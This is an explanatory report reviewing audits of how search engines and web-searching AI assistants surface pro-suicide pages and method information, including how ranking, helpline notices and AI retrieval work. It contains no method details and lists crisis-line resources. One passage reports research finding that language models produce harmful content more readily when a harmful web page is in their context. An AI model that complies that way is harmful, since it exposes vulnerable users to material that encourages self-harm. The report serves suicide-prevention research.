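# Do search engines and AI assistants that search the web expose people at risk to pro-suicide content?

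## How do search engines and AI assistants decide what to show?

People who search the web for information about suicide find crisis lines, medical advice, news reports and statistics, and sometimes pages that encourage suicide or describe ways of dying. For most of the web's history, search engines ranked these pages and people chose which to open. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now run searches themselves, read some of the pages and write an answer. Google also places an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above many of its results. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, reports in its assessment *Google Search* that 75% of American teens and tweens use the AI answers in search results. Many people already turn to AI systems in a suicidal crisis, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). Do these services expose people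 at risk to pro-suicide content, and does an AI that selects and summarises pages make that more or less likely?

Help is available now. The directory Find A Helpline, which the International Association for Suicide Prevention offers through *If you’re in crisis, help is available right now*, lists free and confidential crisis lines in over 150 countries that people can reach by phone, text or online chat. Anyone who is in immediate danger, or in a country without a listed line, can call the local emergency number.

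### What counts as harmful material

Pro-suicide content encourages, promotes or helps with suicide. Method information describes ways of dying by suicide, whether or not it encourages anyone to use them. Neutral reporting covers deaths, statistics or research without arguing for or against suicide, and prevention material discourages suicide or points to support. A page can fit more than one category. For example, an encyclopedia article may be neutral in tone and still contain method information. Exposure means that a person actually sees such material, not just that it is available on the web.

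Researchers study what search engines return through search audits, in which they run a set list of queries and classify the resulting pages. The classification involves judgment and greatly affects the findings. In *Suicide and the internet*, Biddle, Donovan and colleagues (2008) searched for method information on the four most popular engines of May 2007, using twelve search terms and taking the first ten results for each. According to the University of Bristol, where Biddle worked, the 480 results led to 240 different sites, just under half of which held some method information. Dedicated suicide sites made up 90 of the results (19%), and the researchers judged half of these to be encouraging or promoting suicide. The same searches therefore support a headline figure of nearly 50%, 19% or about 9%. The first is a share of sites, while the other two are shares of results and count a site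 each time it appears. The categories also overlapped, with about a fifth of the support and prevention sites containing method information (Reuters Health, 2008).

Audits commonly sort pages by stance into pro-suicide, neutral and anti-suicide, as Durkee, Hadlaczky and colleagues (2011) describe in their review, *Internet Pathways in Suicidality*. Coders must then decide how to classify a page that describes methods dispassionately. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, count a page as pro-suicide if its main content is detailed method information, even if it doesn't encourage suicide. They also separate neutral pages from pages that mix pro- and anti-suicide material, because they suspect that the two affect vulnerable readers differently. Chen, Boggero and colleagues (2021), in *Googling for Suicide*, combine neutral and mixed pages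 into one category, which contained 81% of their Italian sample. *Web‐based support services to help prevent suicide in young people and students* (2022) instead sorts results by function, with one category for forums and other user-written pages, which would include both supportive and destructive forums.

Coders who share a scheme mostly agree with each other. Cheng and Yom-Tov's pairs of coders gave the same label to between 87% and 95% of pages at the first attempt. Estimates vary widely between studies, however. Chen and colleagues cite pro-suicide shares from 0.15% to 42%, and suggest that differences in culture and web policy explain the range. Part of the gap arises because the studies counted different sets of pages. The 0.15% is a share of pages that people had opened, which is evidence about exposure, while the 42% is a share of 100 pages that researchers analysed, which is evidence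 about what is available.

### From query to results page

When someone types a query, a search engine consults an index, a database of pages that its crawlers have already downloaded, rather than the live web. In its guide for website owners, Google says that its crawlers find new pages mainly by following links from known ones, and that its software then analyses each page's text, images and video. Google groups near-duplicate pages and chooses one to represent each group. Some pages never enter the index because the site's owner forbids crawling, the page requires a login or the content is poor. A search engine therefore cannot reach material behind a login, even if public pages link to it.

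Next the engine interprets the query. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes language models that work out what the searcher intends, correct spelling and recognise synonyms. Google's list of ranking systems for developers includes neural matching, which compares the concepts in a query with those in a page, so a page can rank without containing the words the person typed. In a navigational query, the person wants a particular site and usually types its name, so the engine has little choice about what to show. Distress is harder to recognise. In 2022 Google wrote that people in personal crises "search in all kinds of ways", and that it was using a newer AI model to detect more of those searches.

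Relevance ranking then orders pages by how well they appear to match the query. The most basic signal is whether the query's words appear in a page's headings or text. Google also uses aggregated data on how people have interacted with results. Its passage-ranking system assesses individual sections, so a single paragraph can count toward the rank of a long page. Google states that its relevance signals are "not designed to analyse subjective concepts" such as a page's viewpoint. It is referring mainly to political opinion, but a page urging suicide and a page arguing against it can likewise match a query equally well.

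A page's stance on suicide can affect its ranking afterwards, through adjustments for quality and safety. Google looks for signs of expertise and trustworthiness, such as links from other prominent sites, and weights each factor differently depending on the kind of query. In slides on the website of the US National Academies, Google says that its ranking algorithms classify harmful sites as low quality and return them lower in the results. This is called demotion, whereas delisting removes a page from the results. Google's list of ranking systems also includes demotion for sites that attract many valid removal requests. The grounds listed include copyright, defamation, child sexual abuse material and personal information, but not suicide, so the demotion of pro-suicide pages seems to depend on the general quality systems. A demoted page remains in the index and may still appear when few better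 pages match a query.

Google applies different rules to different parts of its results page. The main list consists of ranked links, normally no more than two from one site. Around it, Google places search features such as short extracts and AI Overviews. Google bars these features from showing content that could directly facilitate suicide or self-harm, which is stricter than demoting it. For certain queries, Google also shows a helpline notice, a box with crisis contacts, if it has a partner service in the country. The ranked links still appear beneath the notice, and Cheng and Yom-Tov point out that the same page may include information about methods. Rank matters a good deal because, as Biddle and colleagues note, people rarely look beyond the first page of results.

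### What a search assistant does differently

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model answers a question using documents that the system fetches for it. A search assistant is an AI assistant that can search the web for these documents. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides the process into four stages: formulating a query, retrieving documents, adding them to the model's context and generating the response.

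An AI assistant first has to decide whether to search at all. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documents a tool for developers in which the model, Claude, decides based on the request. Claude searches when the answer depends on recent events or details that may have changed, or when the person asks for a search. It answers directly when the question concerns stable knowledge or is part of a conversation. Developers can use instructions to make it search more or less readily. By these criteria, a request for counselling services in a particular town would probably trigger a search, while a message of distress might not. ChatGPT also searches automatically when current information would help, and OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains how a person can start a search manually.

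The model then writes the query, so the person's own words may never reach a search engine. When ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries, reviews the results and may send more specific queries. If its memory feature is on, it may also add details saved from earlier conversations. Google's AI features send several related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. A vague question can become precise when it is rewritten. If the question is about suicide, the model may turn the query toward support services or toward the literal subject.

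AI retrieval relies heavily on ordinary search. Google's AI Overviews and its conversational search, AI Mode, use the same index and core ranking systems as its list of links, and both can use only pages that are eligible to appear as ordinary results with a snippet. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks results by multiple factors intended to help people find relevant, reliable information. Anthropic lets developers limit Claude's searches to approved sites or exclude specific ones.

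Text from the retrieved pages then goes into the model's context, the material it can draw on as it writes. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result enters the context, and much of it can be irrelevant. In newer versions, the model can first write and run a short program that keeps only the material relevant to the request. This reduces the amount of text the model has to process, but Anthropic does not present it as a safety check.

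Last, the model writes the answer and attaches links. It may give a direct response (the specific information the person asked for), refuse, or redirect the person to help. Claude's citations can quote up to 150 characters of the source. ChatGPT's Sources button, where available, shows the cited pages together with "other relevant links", so the person can be shown a link to a page even if no part of the answer came from it.

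In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google said it aimed to keep AI Overviews, its search summaries, off queries about highly sensitive or dangerous topics. If a query suggested self-harm, the early version of AI Mode was also meant to respond with links and existing search features where appropriate. When this works, the person sees the ranked list of results, whatever it contains, instead of a summary.

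A model can also answer from what it learned in training, without using a web page. Even when a page is in the context, a harmful sentence may come from the model itself. Nawal and colleagues tested many kinds of harmful requests and found that the harmful content in the responses came from the model rather than the page, although models were more likely to comply when a page was present.

### Exposure as a product of three chances

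Exposure through retrieval requires that the assistant searches, that it selects a harmful page, and that harmful content from the page, or a link to it, reaches the answer. The chances of these events multiply:

Exposure through retrieval = P(search) × P(harmful page selected, given a search) × P(harmful content or link reaches the answer, given that selection)

P stands for probability, and the three terms can be called the search rate, selection rate and pass-through rate. A harmful page here is one with pro-suicide content or method information. A narrower definition would lower the selection rate, as it lowers the figures in search audits.

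In this invented example, an assistant receives 1,000 questions about suicide and searches the web for 600 of them (a search rate of 60%). In 30 of those 600 cases (5%), it selects at least one harmful page. In 6 of those 30, the harmful content or a link to it appears in the answer (a pass-through rate of 20%). The overall rate is 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 6 answers in every 1,000. If the assistant searched for all 1,000 questions and the other rates stayed the same, the total would rise to 10. If its pass-through rate also fell by half, the total would be 5, which is lower than the original 6 even though the assistant searched more often.

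In an ordinary web search, the search rate is 100% by definition, and the person sees the list of results and chooses from it. An assistant comes between the person and the list, which adds two points where harmful material can be left out. But an assistant may also send several queries and read more results than a person would, and both raise the selection rate.

Multiplying the three rates is valid only if they all come from the same set of questions. In their main experiments, Nawal and colleagues give the model a page chosen in advance. This isolates what happens after selection but doesn't show how often an assistant would find such a page by itself. Combining a selection rate from one set of questions with a pass-through rate from another could be badly misleading, because the questions most likely to bring up harmful pages may also be the ones that models most often refuse to answer.

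The product overestimates exposure in one respect, because it counts a link in the answer even if the person never opens it. It omits anything the model writes from its training, so an assistant that never searched would score zero but could still give information about suicide methods.

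## How much pro-suicide material do search results contain?

Audits with data from 2005 to 2023 found that between zero and about 40% of search results were harmful. Much of that range comes from how the query is worded. When researchers search for the name of the topic alone, pro-suicide pages usually make up a few percent of the results. Queries about ways of dying bring up several times as many, while queries asking for support bring up almost none. The share also depends on the search engine, the language and how the coders define harm, so a percentage is hard to interpret without those details.

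### The first audits

In the best-known audit, from May 2007, Biddle and colleagues found that about 9% of results led to suicide sites that they judged to encourage suicide. They searched Google, Yahoo, MSN and Ask for twelve terms, all about methods, to copy a typical search by someone looking for instructions. The three sites that came up most often were all pro-suicide, according to the University of Bristol's *Does the internet really influence suicidal behaviour?* (2008), which announced the study. Wikipedia came fourth, and all four sites compared methods in detail.

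The announcement opens with the claim that people who search for suicide methods are more likely to reach sites that encourage suicide than sites that offer help. Its counts for the results as a whole do not support this. About 45 results led to encouraging sites, while 62 (13%) led to prevention or support sites and 59 (12%) to sites that actively discouraged suicide. The claim does hold if all 90 results for dedicated suicide sites count as encouraging, or if it refers only to the individual sites that came up most often.

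Information about suicide methods was much more common than encouragement of suicide. It appeared on almost all of the dedicated suicide sites and factual sites, on 55% of academic and policy sites, and in every news report of a suicide. Google and Yahoo returned the most dedicated suicide sites, while MSN returned the most prevention, support and academic sites.

For *Googling Suicide* (2008), Recupero, Harms and Noble ran four queries on five search engines in August and September 2006. They coded the first 30 results of each search, along with any sponsored links. Three raters labelled every page and then reached a consensus. Of the 616 results, 72 (11.7%) were pro-suicide, 215 (34.9%) anti-suicide and 180 (29.2%) neutral. The rest were unrelated to suicide or would not load. Counting each page only once gives almost the same pro-suicide share, 41 of 373 pages (11.0%). Detailed instructions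 appeared in 102 results, so at least 30 of these were on pages the raters had not labelled pro-suicide.

Pro-suicide pages were a minority, but 18 of the 20 searches returned at least one. A pro-suicide page was the first result in four searches, and the first result contained instructions in nine. The raters chose "neutral" when they were in doubt. Some of the neutral pages had seemed pro-suicide to one rater and anti-suicide to another, and Recupero and colleagues suggest that a suicidal reader could interpret them either way.

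Instructions may also have become easier to find between 2001 and 2005. Recupero and colleagues write that two researchers searched for them in 2001 and found none in 75 results, although a critic replied that such material was already accessible. When Recupero's team ran the same search on the same engine in December 2005, the seventh result led to detailed instructions.

### Did the choice of queries produce the result?

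In the same year as the Bristol study, the psychologist John Grohol objected in the *BMJ* that it had missed the web's larger collection of support sites. *Surfing for Suicide Methods and Help* (Till and Niederkrotenthaler, 2014) cites him for the criticism that such audits leave out search terms a person looking for help might use. If researchers search only for methods, they will mostly find pages about methods, and their percentages can't describe suicide-related searches in general.

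In *Is a person thinking about suicide likely to find help*, Thornton, Handley and colleagues (2017) searched Google for information and support for suicidal thoughts. Of the 329 relevant sites, 68% were preventive, 22% expressed mixed attitudes, 8% were neutral and 1% were explicitly pro-suicide. Irrelevant pages were a bigger obstacle for someone seeking help, since they made up 26% of what Google returned. The 1% is far below the roughly 9% in the Bristol audit, but the two studies also differ in date, search engines and the pages they counted.

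A better test changes the query and keeps everything else the same. Recupero and colleagues' results make this possible, because they list the pro-suicide pages for each search. Across the five engines, the bare word produced 4 of the 72 pro-suicide results, and a single method-worded query produced 37. The other two queries, which asked for instructions in different words, produced 9 and 22. Each query brought up about 150 results, so the pro-suicide share ranged from under 3% to about 24% with the same engines, raters and weeks of data. (The text of the article mentions two searches with 16 pro-suicide results each. The accompanying table shows no more than nine for any search, and its figures add up to the correct total. Sixteen is the number of pages in those searches that linked to pro-suicide sites.)

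The number of results with contact details for crisis or prevention services also varied by query. The word alone returned 111, one of the queries asking for instructions returned only 22, and the query with the most pro-suicide results returned 63. A person could therefore see pro-suicide results and an offer of help on the same page.

Till and Niederkrotenthaler designed their audit to compare queries. On February 11, 2013, they searched for the word "suicide" alone, four phrases about methods and two about getting help, using the American and Austrian versions of Google and the combined Yahoo/Bing engine. They switched off all filters and took the first three pages of results. They checked each linked page for 20 features, based on media guidelines for reporting suicide and on earlier audits, rather than giving it one overall stance. Nine features counted as harmful, such as details of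 a method or a portrayal of suicide as heroic, and eleven as protective, such as warning signs or contact details for a support service. The two coders agreed more than 96% of the time on every feature.

Across the 731 pages analysed, protective features outnumbered harmful ones by 2.8 to 1 in the American results and by 2 to 1 in the Austrian results. These averages combine queries with very different results. Among the American results, details of a method appeared on 1 of 62 pages for the bare word and 1 of 139 for the two help-worded queries together, but on between 43% and 58% of pages for the four method-worded queries. Contact details for a support service appeared on 79% of pages for the bare word and at least 84% for the help-worded queries, but on between 10% and 37% for the method-worded ones. Sponsored links to professional help were also rare or absent when the query was about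 methods.

The Austrian results were less uniform. Two of the four queries about methods produced pages with slightly fewer harmful features, on average, than the bare word. This is partly because the score gives equal weight to very different features. Pages found with the bare word more often named someone who had died or mentioned a location, and each of these counted as much as a description of a method. The ratio of protective to harmful features is therefore a poor guide to how many pages encourage suicide.

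Till and Niederkrotenthaler also compared each page's content with its rank in the search results. In the American results, higher-ranked pages had more harmful features. The Austrian results showed a similar tendency that was not quite statistically significant (P = .06), but higher-ranked pages there had significantly fewer protective features. In both countries, pages with more harmful features had fewer links pointing to them. *Hyperlinked Suicide*, a study of how suicide-related sites link to one another, similarly describes pro-suicide sites as "rare and marginal". Such sites can still appear high in the results for a particular query.

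The wording of the query also mattered in Chinese. In *Searching for suicide-related information on Chinese websites*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2017) examined the first three pages of results for six search terms, run in March 2016 on Google and Yahoo, Taiwan's two most popular search engines. Of the 375 pages they analysed, 16.3% were pro-suicide, and almost all of these were user-generated. For two queries about suicide methods, 31.7% and 28.3% of the pages returned were harmful, compared with 4.3% for the word "suicide" alone.

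Those Taiwanese figures appear in the Italian audit, which searched only for the bare word. A different team, also Chen and colleagues, carried out that audit. It took the first 100 results from each of five search engines and, after removing duplicates, analysed 64 pages. Four (6.3%) were explicitly pro-suicide and eight (12.5%) were anti-suicide. With so few pages, classifying one differently would have changed the pro-suicide share by about 1.6 percentage points.

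Grohol was right that the Bristol percentages don't represent all searches about suicide. But Biddle and colleagues had asked what a person looking for methods would find, and later comparisons confirm that such a person gets much worse results than someone who types only the word "suicide" or asks for help. An overall figure would need to weight each query by how often people at risk use it. Till and Niederkrotenthaler noted in 2014 that nobody yet knew which terms people at risk used.

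### Repeated audits

Search results change constantly, so some researchers have repeated the same searches years later. *The Representation of Suicide on the Internet* (Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman, 2012) compares the first 100 Google results for "suicide" in April 2005, April 2009 and January 2012. Excluding unrelated and unavailable pages, 5 of 84 were pro-suicide in 2005 (6%), 3 of 48 in 2009 (6%) and none of 82 in 2012, though seven of the 2012 pages combined pro-suicide and preventive material. The share of clearly preventive pages was 75% in 2005, 56% in 2009 and 78% in 2012.

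The dip in 2009 occurred largely because nearly half of that year's results were unrelated to suicide, mainly because a band and a pornographic site with the word in their names had become more prominent. Westerlund and colleagues suggest that prevention organisations may have pushed pro-suicide pages out of the first 100 results by 2012 by deliberately improving their own rankings. They add that the number of pro-suicide sites had not necessarily fallen, and that people who wanted to find them could still do so easily.

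The trend was the opposite for queries about suicide methods. In 2014, Biddle's team repeated its 2007 audit, again checking the first ten results for twelve search terms on four engines. Dedicated suicide sites rose from 19% of results in 2007 to 23% in 2014, while formal help sites fell from 13% to 6.5%. The 23% includes dedicated sites of every stance, so it doesn't measure the share of results that were pro-suicide.

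Other kinds of page changed more. Blogs and discussion forums grew from 3% of results to 18.5%, and factual sites that describe and evaluate methods grew from 9% to 21.7%. A person searching for methods in 2014 was therefore much more likely to find them described in a neutral tone, on a page that many coding schemes would not count as pro-suicide. The team answered Grohol's objection by narrowing its claim, acknowledging that it had not searched for help sites and so couldn't judge the balance between harmful and preventive material online.

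*Content analysis of suicide-related online portrayals* (2020) repeated the American and Austrian audit with results from 2018. In both countries, pages contained more protective features than in the earlier audit, but also more harmful ones. Protective features grew faster, so the ratio of protective to harmful features improved to 3.3 to 1 in the United States and 2.4 to 1 in Austria. The study describes the change as possible polarisation.

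### Engines, languages and suggested searches in 2021

In *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues compared Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in March 2021. They ran ten queries in English and ten Spanish equivalents, set up to resemble searches by people in the United States, and collected the first 20 results for each, giving 400 results per engine and 1,200 in total. Some queries were popular searches. Others came from research on the searches of people later admitted to hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which makes this audit somewhat more realistic than earlier ones.

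The researchers counted a page as harmful if it encouraged, promoted or facilitated suicide, or if it discussed suicide options. By this definition, 22% of Bing's results were harmful, 19% of DuckDuckGo's and 7% of Google's. Pages that encouraged suicide made up 10%, 8% and 4% of results, respectively. The definition left out safety information that a reader could misuse, which lowered the count. But two people coded each page and either could flag it as harmful, which raised the count.

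Six of the ten queries referred to a particular method. On Bing and DuckDuckGo, the harmful share was 20 percentage points higher for these queries than for the four general ones. On Google, the difference was about four points and not statistically significant. The harmful share was also lower in Spanish than in English, by 18 points on Bing and 15 points on DuckDuckGo, while Google's results hardly differed between the two languages.

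In the study's regression model, which estimates the contribution of each factor, about 40% of Bing's results for specific English queries were harmful, compared with 35% of DuckDuckGo's and 10% of Google's. For general English queries, the figures were 20%, 15% and 6%. A person's chance of meeting harmful material thus depended on both the engine and the query, and Google's advantage was greatest for the queries that Borge and colleagues consider most dangerous.

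Spanish searches returned a smaller share of harmful pages than English ones. Borge and colleagues suspect this is due more to a smaller supply of Spanish-language pages than to better filtering. Spanish searches also offered less help. Relevant pages more often lacked any support information, and helpline notices appeared for 13% of Spanish searches compared with 53% of English ones. In an earlier comparison of Chinese and English results, Cheng (2010) found that government or professional mental health sites made up 1.3% of the Chinese sites and 13.3% of the English ones.

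Google showed a helpline notice for 55% of searches, Bing for 35% and DuckDuckGo for 10%. Specific queries were less likely to trigger a notice than general ones, although they returned more harmful pages on two of the three engines. One query that expressed despair without mentioning suicide or a method triggered no notice on any engine in either language.

Search engines also suggest further searches, which can lead people to material they did not ask for. DuckDuckGo showed no suggestions for any of the queries. For the English queries, only Bing made suggestions, of which 44% pointed towards self-harm or harming animals and 56% towards support. The supportive suggestions followed general queries, while the harmful ones followed specific queries and the query that expressed despair. For the Spanish queries, 11% of Google's suggestions were harmful and none of Bing's were. The numbers are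 small, as Bing's 44% is only about 15 suggestions. Advertising was less of a concern, because the searches produced only ten advertisements and none encouraged suicide or discussed options.

Most of the harmful pages were on general-purpose services. Across the three engines, 192 results (16%) were harmful. The researchers classified 45% of these as blogs and 40% as social media, and 48 came from two question-and-answer sites open to any subject. An engine that excluded every dedicated suicide site would still have returned many of the harmful pages. On one of the question-and-answer sites, 73% of the harmful pages also carried support information, compared with 17% of pages in the whole sample.

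### The study for Ofcom and its 22%

The largest of these audits covers suicide, eating disorders and self-injury without suicidal intent. *One Click Away*, by Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues, reports that 22% of 37,647 search result links celebrated, glorified or gave instructions for one of these behaviours. The researchers collected the links from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and AOL between March 3 and March 20, 2023. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, commissioned the study from the Network Contagion Research Institute, a US research group.

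The 22% figure covers suicide, self-injury and eating disorders together. For suicide alone, it was 12%, or 1,580 of 13,054 links, compared with 25% for self-injury and 29% for eating disorders. Fewer than one in five of the harmful links in the combined total concerned suicide.

The 22% is a share of links, although some headings in the report refer to one in five "searches". The researchers ran 450 searches and collected up to 100 links from each. That share could mean that every search returned some harmful material, or that a minority of searches returned a lot and the rest returned none. It also doesn't measure how many people saw the material.

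The choice of search terms raised the figure considerably. The researchers selected ten terms for each of the three behaviours, mixing common phrases with coded terms that online communities use to avoid moderation. Coded terms contributed 19 of the 22 percentage points, and terms in general use contributed 3. The report concludes that people are six times more likely to encounter harmful content when they use coded terms. However, that ratio compares shares of the total, so it also depends on how many of the 30 terms were coded. Coded terms matter for people who already belong to these communities or pick up the vocabulary on social media, but someone new to the subject would be unlikely to type them.

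The total also includes image and video searches. Half of all the harmful links came from image searches, where 28% of results were harmful, compared with 20% for web searches and 16% for video. The researchers turned off safe search, a filter for explicit results, when they ran the web searches, so their figures do not reflect what a child would see with the filter on.

Jussim and colleagues defined harm broadly. Their definition covered encouragement or praise of the behaviour, material that romanticised or normalised it, and depictions of it outside a clear context of prevention or recovery. They classed pages separately as "extreme" if they urged people to act or gave instructions for serious self-injury. Only 27 of the 13,054 suicide links (0.2%) were extreme. A further 37% were "ambiguous", which included encyclopedia entries, art, memorial pages, material on assisted dying and detailed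 personal accounts. Some of these pages may contain method information, which the study did not code separately. Adding the ambiguous links to the harmful ones would give 49%, but this would count memorial pages as potential promotion of suicide.

The coding was uncertain. Two coders independently spent up to a minute on each link, and they agreed on 63% of suicide links and 79% of self-injury links. The 37% of suicide links they disagreed on is about three times the share that ended up labelled harmful. A third person settled disagreements. If that person chose a different category from both coders, senior researchers corrected a clear error or labelled the link ambiguous. Jussim and colleagues advise readers to treat all their percentages as approximations.

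Even so, harmful links appeared near the top of the results. Across all three behaviours, 19% of first results and 22% of the top five were harmful. Position mattered more within individual services. In Google's web search, 7% of first results and 20% of the top five were harmful. Jussim and colleagues do not report these figures separately for suicide.

Between 11% and 13% of the suicide links on each of the five engines were harmful. Google returned fewer irrelevant links than the others. Excluding irrelevant links, the harmful share was between 15% and 17% on every engine. By contrast, Borge and colleagues had found a threefold gap between Google and Bing two years earlier. The difference could come from the 2023 audit's coded terms, image and video results, greater depth or British setting, as well as from changes in the engines. Together, the two studies do not establish that one engine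 is safer in general, but they suggest that Google's advantage on plainly worded queries in 2021 did not carry over to the mix of terms and services in the 2023 audit.

### The audits side by side

The percentages below measure different things, as described in the last column. All the data are from March 2023 or earlier, before Google placed AI-written summaries above its results. Where the table gives a publication year, the searches took place in or before that year.

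| Audit | Date of data | Engines | Queries and depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westerlund and colleagues | April 2005, April 2009, January 2012 | Google | Bare word; first 100 results | Pro-suicide pages: 6%, 6%, 0% |
| Recupero and colleagues | August–September 2006 | Five | Four queries; first 30 results and sponsored links | Pro-suicide results: 11.7% of 616 |
| Biddle and colleagues | May 2007 | Four | Twelve method-worded queries; first ten results | Encouraging suicide sites: about 9% of 480 results |
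| Till and Niederkrotenthaler | February 2013 | Two, in two countries | Seven queries of three kinds; first three pages | Protective to harmful features: 2.8 to 1 (US), 2 to 1 (Austria) |
| Bristol repeat | 2014 | Four | Twelve method-worded queries; first ten results | Dedicated suicide sites of any stance: 23% of results |
| Chen and colleagues (Taiwan) | March 2016 | Two | Six queries; first three pages | Pro-suicide pages: 16.3% of 375 |
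| Thornton and colleagues | Published 2017 | Google | Searches for help with suicidal thoughts | Explicitly pro-suicide sites: 1% of 329 relevant sites |
| *Content analysis of suicide-related online portrayals* | 2018 | Popular engines, in two countries | Same procedure as in 2013 | Protective to harmful features: 3.3 to 1 (US), 2.4 to 1 (Austria) |
| Chen and colleagues (Italy) | Published 2021 | Five | Bare word; first 100 results | Explicitly pro-suicide pages: 6.3% of 64 |
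| Borge and colleagues | March 2021 | Three | Ten queries in each of two languages; first 20 results | Pages encouraging suicide or discussing options: Bing 22%, DuckDuckGo 19%, Google 7% |
| Jussim and colleagues | March 2023 | Five | Ten suicide terms, some possibly coded; first 100 web, image and video results | Links promoting suicide: 12% of 13,054 |

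## Is relevance ranking itself the cause?

Someone who searches about suicide may see a harmful page because they searched for that kind of page, because few other pages on the web match their query, or because the search engine ranks it above safer pages that match just as well. Neither search companies nor prevention organisations can control what a person in distress types, but search companies can change their ranking and prevention organisations can publish more pages.

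The audits show that the wording matters a great deal. It is less clear how much the engine adds.

### The argument from comparison

In March 2021, Borge and colleagues entered the same 20 queries on three search engines, using one browser in private mode. The share of harmful results was three times as high on Bing as on Google. The wording of the queries alone can't explain that difference, so something about the engines must explain part of it.

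The difference could come from the engines' indexes rather than their ranking, because each engine can rank only the pages in the index it uses. Google may have returned fewer harmful pages because it had never indexed them, or because it had more safe pages to choose from. Timing is a smaller concern. The study gives only the month of the searches, and results change from week to week, but random changes would be unlikely to favour Google so strongly across 20 queries.

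Some of the evidence points towards ranking. A quarter of the harmful pages came from two very large question-and-answer sites, which Google is unlikely to have left out of its index. Google also had a public policy on self-harm at the time, while Bing and DuckDuckGo had none. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) cites a 2021 audit of five engines that found a similar gap for conspiracy theories, with every engine except Google consistently returning pages that promoted them. Google chose which audit to cite, but the result is what one would expect if Google gave more weight to quality in general.

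The 2023 study for Ofcom found that the share of harmful results for suicide searches was nearly equal across the five search engines it tested. This doesn't refute the argument, because one clear case of the same words producing different results is enough to support it.

We can test this better with the same study by comparing the top of an engine's list with the full list. Every page on the list is already in the index, so pages missing from the index cannot explain why harmful ones cluster at one end. The figures below use the counts that Jussim and colleagues give for ordinary web searches, with suicide, self-injury and eating disorders combined. Google's full-list figures are the total minus the counts for the other four engines.

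| Engine | Harmful, top five results | Harmful, whole list | Irrelevant, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20% | 28% | 17% |
| Bing | 22% | 17% | 33% |
| DuckDuckGo | 34% | 25% | 31% |
| Yahoo | 24% | 15% | 24% |
| AOL | 19% | 13% | 27% |

Harmful pages were less common at the top of Google's results than in its list as a whole, which is what demotion would produce. On the other four engines, they were more common at the top. Irrelevant pages may explain some of this, because they tend to appear further down a list and lower the share of harmful pages there. The top-five figures are also based on at most 150 results per engine. Even so, the pattern on those four engines matches Till and Niederkrotenthaler's American results from 2013, in which higher-ranked pages had more harmful features.

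Google's results had the largest share of harmful pages overall and the smallest share of irrelevant ones. The two may be connected, since an engine that is good at matching obscure terms will find more of whatever those terms refer to, which for queries like these can mean more harmful pages.

DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and AOL take most of their web links from Bing, so the four engines draw on much the same index. The share of harmful results still ranged from 13% to 25% among them, which suggests that how an engine handles pages after indexing matters. A cleaner experiment would apply different ranking rules to one fixed set of pages. Google says it evaluates every proposed ranking change before launch, so it could run this experiment, but outside researchers can't.

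### Why a harmful page can be the best match

Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* lists relevance first among its ranking factors, which are roughly in order of importance. Microsoft defines relevance as how closely a page matches the intent behind a query, judged partly by the words on the page and in links to it. If someone asks about a suicide method, a page that answers the question matches both the words and the apparent intent. A prevention page deliberately does not answer it, so it would rank lower on relevance alone.

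User behaviour may strengthen the effect. Bing ranks results partly by which ones people open and whether they stay on the page or quickly return to the search. A person who wants details of a suicide method and finds them will probably stay. Engagement data does not distinguish this visit from a visit to a harmless page, such as a recipe.

Quality comes second on Microsoft's list and can counteract relevance. A simplified model shows how. Suppose an engine scores each page from 0 to 1 on relevance and on quality, and combines them using a weight *w*:

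Score = *w* × relevance + (1 − *w*) × quality

In this invented example, a harmful page scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.2 for quality, while a prevention page scores 0.5 for relevance and 0.9 for quality. If *w*, the weight on relevance, is 0.7 and quality gets the remaining 0.3, the harmful page ranks higher, with 0.69 against 0.62. If *w* is 0.6, the harmful page gets 0.62 and the prevention page 0.66, so the order reverses. A small difference in weighting could therefore lead two engines with identical indexes to show these pages in opposite orders. Real ranking systems use many more signals and vary their weights from query to query.

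If someone searches for a rare or coded term that a prevention page never uses, the page's relevance might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. With *w* at 0.6, its score would drop to 0.42, below the harmful page's 0.62. The engine would have to reduce *w* below about 0.47 to put the prevention page first, and at that setting it would often return reputable pages that have little to do with the query.

Researchers use the term "data void" for a search term that matches few reliable pages. Ranking can reorder the pages that match a term, but it cannot supply safer ones. If only six safe pages match, a list of ten must include four others, unless the engine shows a shorter list or accepts looser matches. Jussim and colleagues included coded terms partly to test for data voids. They interpret the large share of harmful links that these terms produced as a sign that filtering works fairly well for common words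 and much less well for disguised ones. The figures are equally consistent with a shortage of safe pages, because the study did not measure how many existed for each term.

A shortage of matching content can also protect searchers, as it may have done for the Spanish queries in the 2021 audit. Borge and colleagues note that the Spanish version of a large question-and-answer site was only about five years old and probably had fewer posts to match the queries. This protection is accidental and would weaken as more people posted in Spanish.

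In a navigational query, a person searches for a particular site, so there is one correct result, and giving more weight to quality would not make another site a better answer. The engine can return the site, with or without a warning or an offer of help, or withhold it, which amounts to delisting it for that query. The person has already learned of the site somewhere else, so ranking explains less of the exposure than it does when an unfamiliar site appears in response to a general question. The UK dispute over whether search engines should return pro-suicide sites at all concerns the law as well as ranking.

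### Competition for the same words

How many safe pages match a query depends partly on their wording. Search engine optimisation means writing and structuring a page so that it ranks higher for chosen words, and prevention services are among many kinds of sites that may use it. Philips, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *The search term ‘suicide’ is being used*, describe how the word led people to online casinos in Google searches from 2021.

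Phillips, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Is ‘Suicide’ Themed Search Engine Optimisation Likely to Be Harmful?*, asked whether this use of the word does harm or good. They examined 800 Google results from June 2023 using signal detection theory. This theory separates how distinguishable two kinds of thing are (d′, pronounced "d-prime") from how much evidence a detector needs before it reports the kind it is looking for (β, or beta). A simple error rate combines the two.

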